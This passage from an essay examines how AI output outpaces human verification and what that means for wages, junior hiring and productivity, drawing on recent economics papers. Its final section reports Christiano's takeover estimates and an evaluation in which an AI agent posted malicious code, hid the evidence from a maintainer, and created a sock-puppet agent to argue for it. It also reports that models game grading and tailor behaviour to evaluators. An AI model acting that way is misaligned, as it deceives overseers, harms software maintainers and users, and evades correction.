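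The other mechanism, the "codifier's curse", affects people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects a contract that AI has drafted, the firm can train the next model on the correction, which makes the lawyer a little less necessary.

Experts could refuse to correct work for AI developers, but refusing would not be in any one expert's interest. Imagine 1,000 lawyers who can each earn $5,000 by correcting contracts for an AI developer. Each lawyer's corrections reduce every lawyer's future earnings by $50. By accepting, a lawyer gains $5,000 and loses only $50 more than by refusing, so everyone accepts. Each of them then loses $50,000 in future earnings, ten times the fee.

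The size of this effect depends on how much an AI model can learn from a correction. For example, a saved edit shows what the lawyer changed but may not show why. Catalini and colleagues include a "capture rate" for this learning in their economic model but do not estimate it.

### Does checking have to take human time?

A shortage of experts matters less if machines can do the checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes, much as Catalini and colleagues do, that people must inspect at least a fixed share of AI's output. Better AI reduces the checking needed per page, but doubling the output still doubles the human checking. Liang also says that tests and formal proofs could stop human checking from growing in proportion to output. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme example.

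A formula from Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, makes the dependence on human time a matter of degree. If machines can check a share m of the work, then

share checked = m + (1 − m) × human capacity / human checking needed

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose machines can check 20% of the work and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If AI doubles the amount of work, the share falls to 40%. If machines can check 90%, the same doubling only lowers the share from 95% to 92.5%.

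Catalini and colleagues deal with automatic checks partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes a test, they count it as execution rather than verification. Under this definition, any remaining verification needs people, but there may be little of it left.

Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to verify AI, because two similar models may make the same mistakes. If a model makes a mistake in 10% of contracts and an independent checker misses one mistake in ten, 1% of contracts go out with a mistake. If the checker misses every mistake the first model makes, 10% do. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared mistakes make checking much less reliable, but the evidence varies by task. The AI judge of freelance projects was far too lenient, while Rosset and colleagues' verifier did about as well as people at checking web tasks.

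Another weakness of the formula for the cost to verify is that it counts waiting as work. Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour spends ten hours reviewing a corporate strategy whose results will appear in three years. The review costs $1,000, but with experience set at 1, the formula gives $600,000 because it counts the expert's wage for all three years, at 2,000 working hours a year.

Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains responsible until the result is known. Responsibility does have a cost, but that cost depends on the likely loss and not on the expert's hourly wage. If the strategy has a 5% chance of an undetected flaw that would cost the firm $200,000, the expected loss is $10,000. The expert can also do other work while waiting, just as an investor can back ten companies at once. A more realistic formula would be

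cost to verify = wage × hours spent checking + expected loss from mistakes that the check misses

This would move many slow tasks out of the risk zone. The only ones left there would be those where a hidden mistake does great or irreversible damage. Waiting can be costly for other reasons, such as a patent running out, but those costs don't rise with the checker's wage.

### Acemoglu's easy and hard tasks

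The economist Daron Acemoglu also thought that a lack of good measures would limit what AI adds to the economy, but he expected this to happen because AI would have difficulty learning the work. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years.

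Acemoglu estimated the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5% of the economy and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65%. He then lowered his estimate to less than 0.53% because the early evidence on savings came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

According to MIT Sloan, actions in an easy task lead directly to outcomes, and success is easy to measure. Diagnosing a persistent cough is a hard task because the right decision depends on many details of the patient's situation, and there may be no objective record of success for AI to learn from.

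Events since 2024 have supported part of this reasoning. AI's most impressive results have been mathematical proofs, which a program can check. But those proofs also required long chains of reasoning in which no single step was directly linked to the outcome, so AI can do some tasks that are hard in that sense. AI has also improved at work that has no answer key, such as whole freelance projects. Developers now write rubrics and build environments for tasks that had no outcome measure when Acemoglu wrote, so the boundary between easy and hard tasks can shift.

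AI can therefore probably affect a much larger share of tasks than the early studies suggested. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that many other economists had forecast far bigger effects. Adding up savings on existing tasks also leaves out the value of anything new that AI discovers.

None of this shows how much productivity will rise over the ten years. The time AI saves depends on how long its work takes to check as well as on what it can do. In OpenAI's calculation for GDPval, reviewing GPT-5's work and redoing its failures used up most of the time it saved. Newer models fail less often, which reduces the time spent redoing work but not the time spent reviewing it.

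### When doing the work produces the data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a different obstacle, a shortage of data, which tends to shrink because people produce data whenever they work. Developers can train AI on a call centre's transcripts or a law firm's cases, for example. Once AI can do a task more cheaply than people, it takes over the task, and its work produces more data.

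Whether AI eventually takes over every task depends on two numbers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The returns to data, η, measure how strongly additional data raise AI's productivity. If each task produces data only about itself, automation becomes complete when

σ ≤ 1/η

If η is 0.5, for example, the threshold for σ is 2. Below the threshold, tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A hospital can't replace nursing with more X-rays, so it keeps paying for nursing, records of nursing accumulate, and AI gradually learns to do it. Above the threshold, firms can concentrate on tasks for which they already have plenty of data, and people may keep doing the rest. Data from one task can also help AI learn another. If such links connect all tasks, even indirectly, AI eventually automates every task, whatever the values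 of σ and η.

If the stock of capital doesn't grow, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, people might do half of all tasks after four years, a quarter after 16 and an eighth after 64. AI could do many of the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply.

When automation becomes complete in the model, wages rise at first and then stagnate, because workers supply the data that replaces them. This extends the codifier's curse to the whole workforce. It also weakens the case for expecting lasting high pay for unmeasured work, since doing that work produces the data that ends its advantage. However, all workers in the model earn the same wage, so it can't show whether tutors would gain relative to payroll clerks in the meantime. If capital grows too, output explodes while wages still stagnate, which is very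 different from Acemoglu's forecast.

Farboodi and colleagues also find that firms invest in the wrong mix of tasks, because each firm ignores the benefit of its data to others. When tasks are poor substitutes, society would gain if firms initially put more capital into the tasks with the least data.

In the model, more work produces more useful data. That assumption is doubtful for work that is hard to measure. Recordings of a million tutoring sessions would include what the tutors said, but not which children understood fractions a year later. AI could learn from them to imitate an average tutor, but it would need some record of the results to learn what good tutors do differently.

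### What has happened to junior jobs

The most cited evidence that AI is already reducing junior employment comes from American payroll records. Gan reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a 16% relative fall in the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, starting in late 2022. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. A relative fall doesn't necessarily mean that jobs disappeared. If employment in the comparison group grew by 19%, flat employment among the young workers would count as a 16% relative fall.

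Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern inside firms, using the career records of about 65 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. Adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more, and their senior employment showed no break. This pattern is consistent with the start of the missing junior loop.

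But jobs that AI can help with are often jobs that people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler (2026) included both characteristics in the same analysis of hiring, the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. Some of the fall in junior hiring may therefore have come from changes in remote work.

Gan studied whether jobs are shrinking where people mainly produce work ("execution") rather than judge whether it is correct ("evaluation"). An AI model scored all 19,265 task descriptions in the O*NET database for how much execution they involve. For 200 random tasks, its scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four people's scores, although the four often disagreed.

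White-collar occupations that involve more execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012. The pattern did not change after 2022, so generative AI can't have started it. Most of the difference was between broad families of occupations. When Gan compared occupations only within the same family, the estimated effect shrank from about −0.70 to −0.14. The families may have grown at different rates for many reasons besides how much execution they involve.

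This result is compatible with the payroll study. Gan looked at whole occupations, and if firms hire fewer juniors but keep their senior staff, total employment in an occupation may barely change for several years. Gan also tested for a change among people of entry age and found none, but the survey used for that test does not measure hiring. Employment did become more negatively related to AI exposure between 2022 and 2025 than from 2019 to 2022. Gan does not attribute this to AI, partly because the comparison doesn't account for remote work.

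Research on a Chinese recruitment site is consistent with the American studies of hiring. Occupations more exposed to AI had a declining share of vacancies, and employers asked for more education and experience in them. After ChatGPT's release, these occupations also received more applications, but employers gave fewer positive responses. Junior applicants are most at risk if employers want experience but offer fewer ways to get it.

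The predicted change in pay has less support. In the American payroll records, firms adjusted the number of young workers they employed, not their pay. In Gan's analysis, wages are positively associated with execution, whereas Catalini and colleagues expect pay to fall as execution becomes cheap. Wages may respond later than hiring, so these results do not rule out the prediction.

It is also too early to observe a shortage of senior experts. Graduates who were not hired in 2023 would not be senior lawyers or engineers yet even if they had been. Gan's model includes this delay, and Gan says the prediction remains untested.

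Pressure on existing experts may appear sooner. Gan examined ICLR, a large AI conference where researchers review each other's papers. The number of reviews, which is the easiest part of reviewing to count, has kept up with the growth in submissions, at about four per paper since 2021. But reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. Shorter reviews can be just as good, but less confident reviewers probably check papers less well.

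### Christiano's warning

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human preferences, argued that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. The losses could be harder to notice than job losses, which show up in payroll records. For example, a government might use AI to reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. If AI improves every such number faster than the thing it stands for, officials could base decisions on these numbers for years while conditions got worse.

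In 2019 Christiano thought that failure would probably not look like a powerful AI system suddenly defeating humanity. His view in November 2026 was more alarming. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that, in lectures in Toronto, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals without people being able to stop them. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

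Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. It then hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code.

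People have long used bad measures, though, and have often replaced them once they saw the harm. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and MedTech halved its quota of AI queries after three months. AI can also improve measures by reading thousands of written answers for schools that could once afford only multiple-choice tests. On this view, society will get more of what it can measure, notice what it is losing and start measuring that too.

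This is a good reason to doubt that every faulty measure leads to disaster, but it holds only if people notice the harm while they can still reverse it. Some harms take years to appear. Christiano observes in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants, so they may hide other harms. Christiano expects better graders to help for only the next few generations of models. If he is right about how fast AI is advancing, people may have little time to learn from their mistakes.
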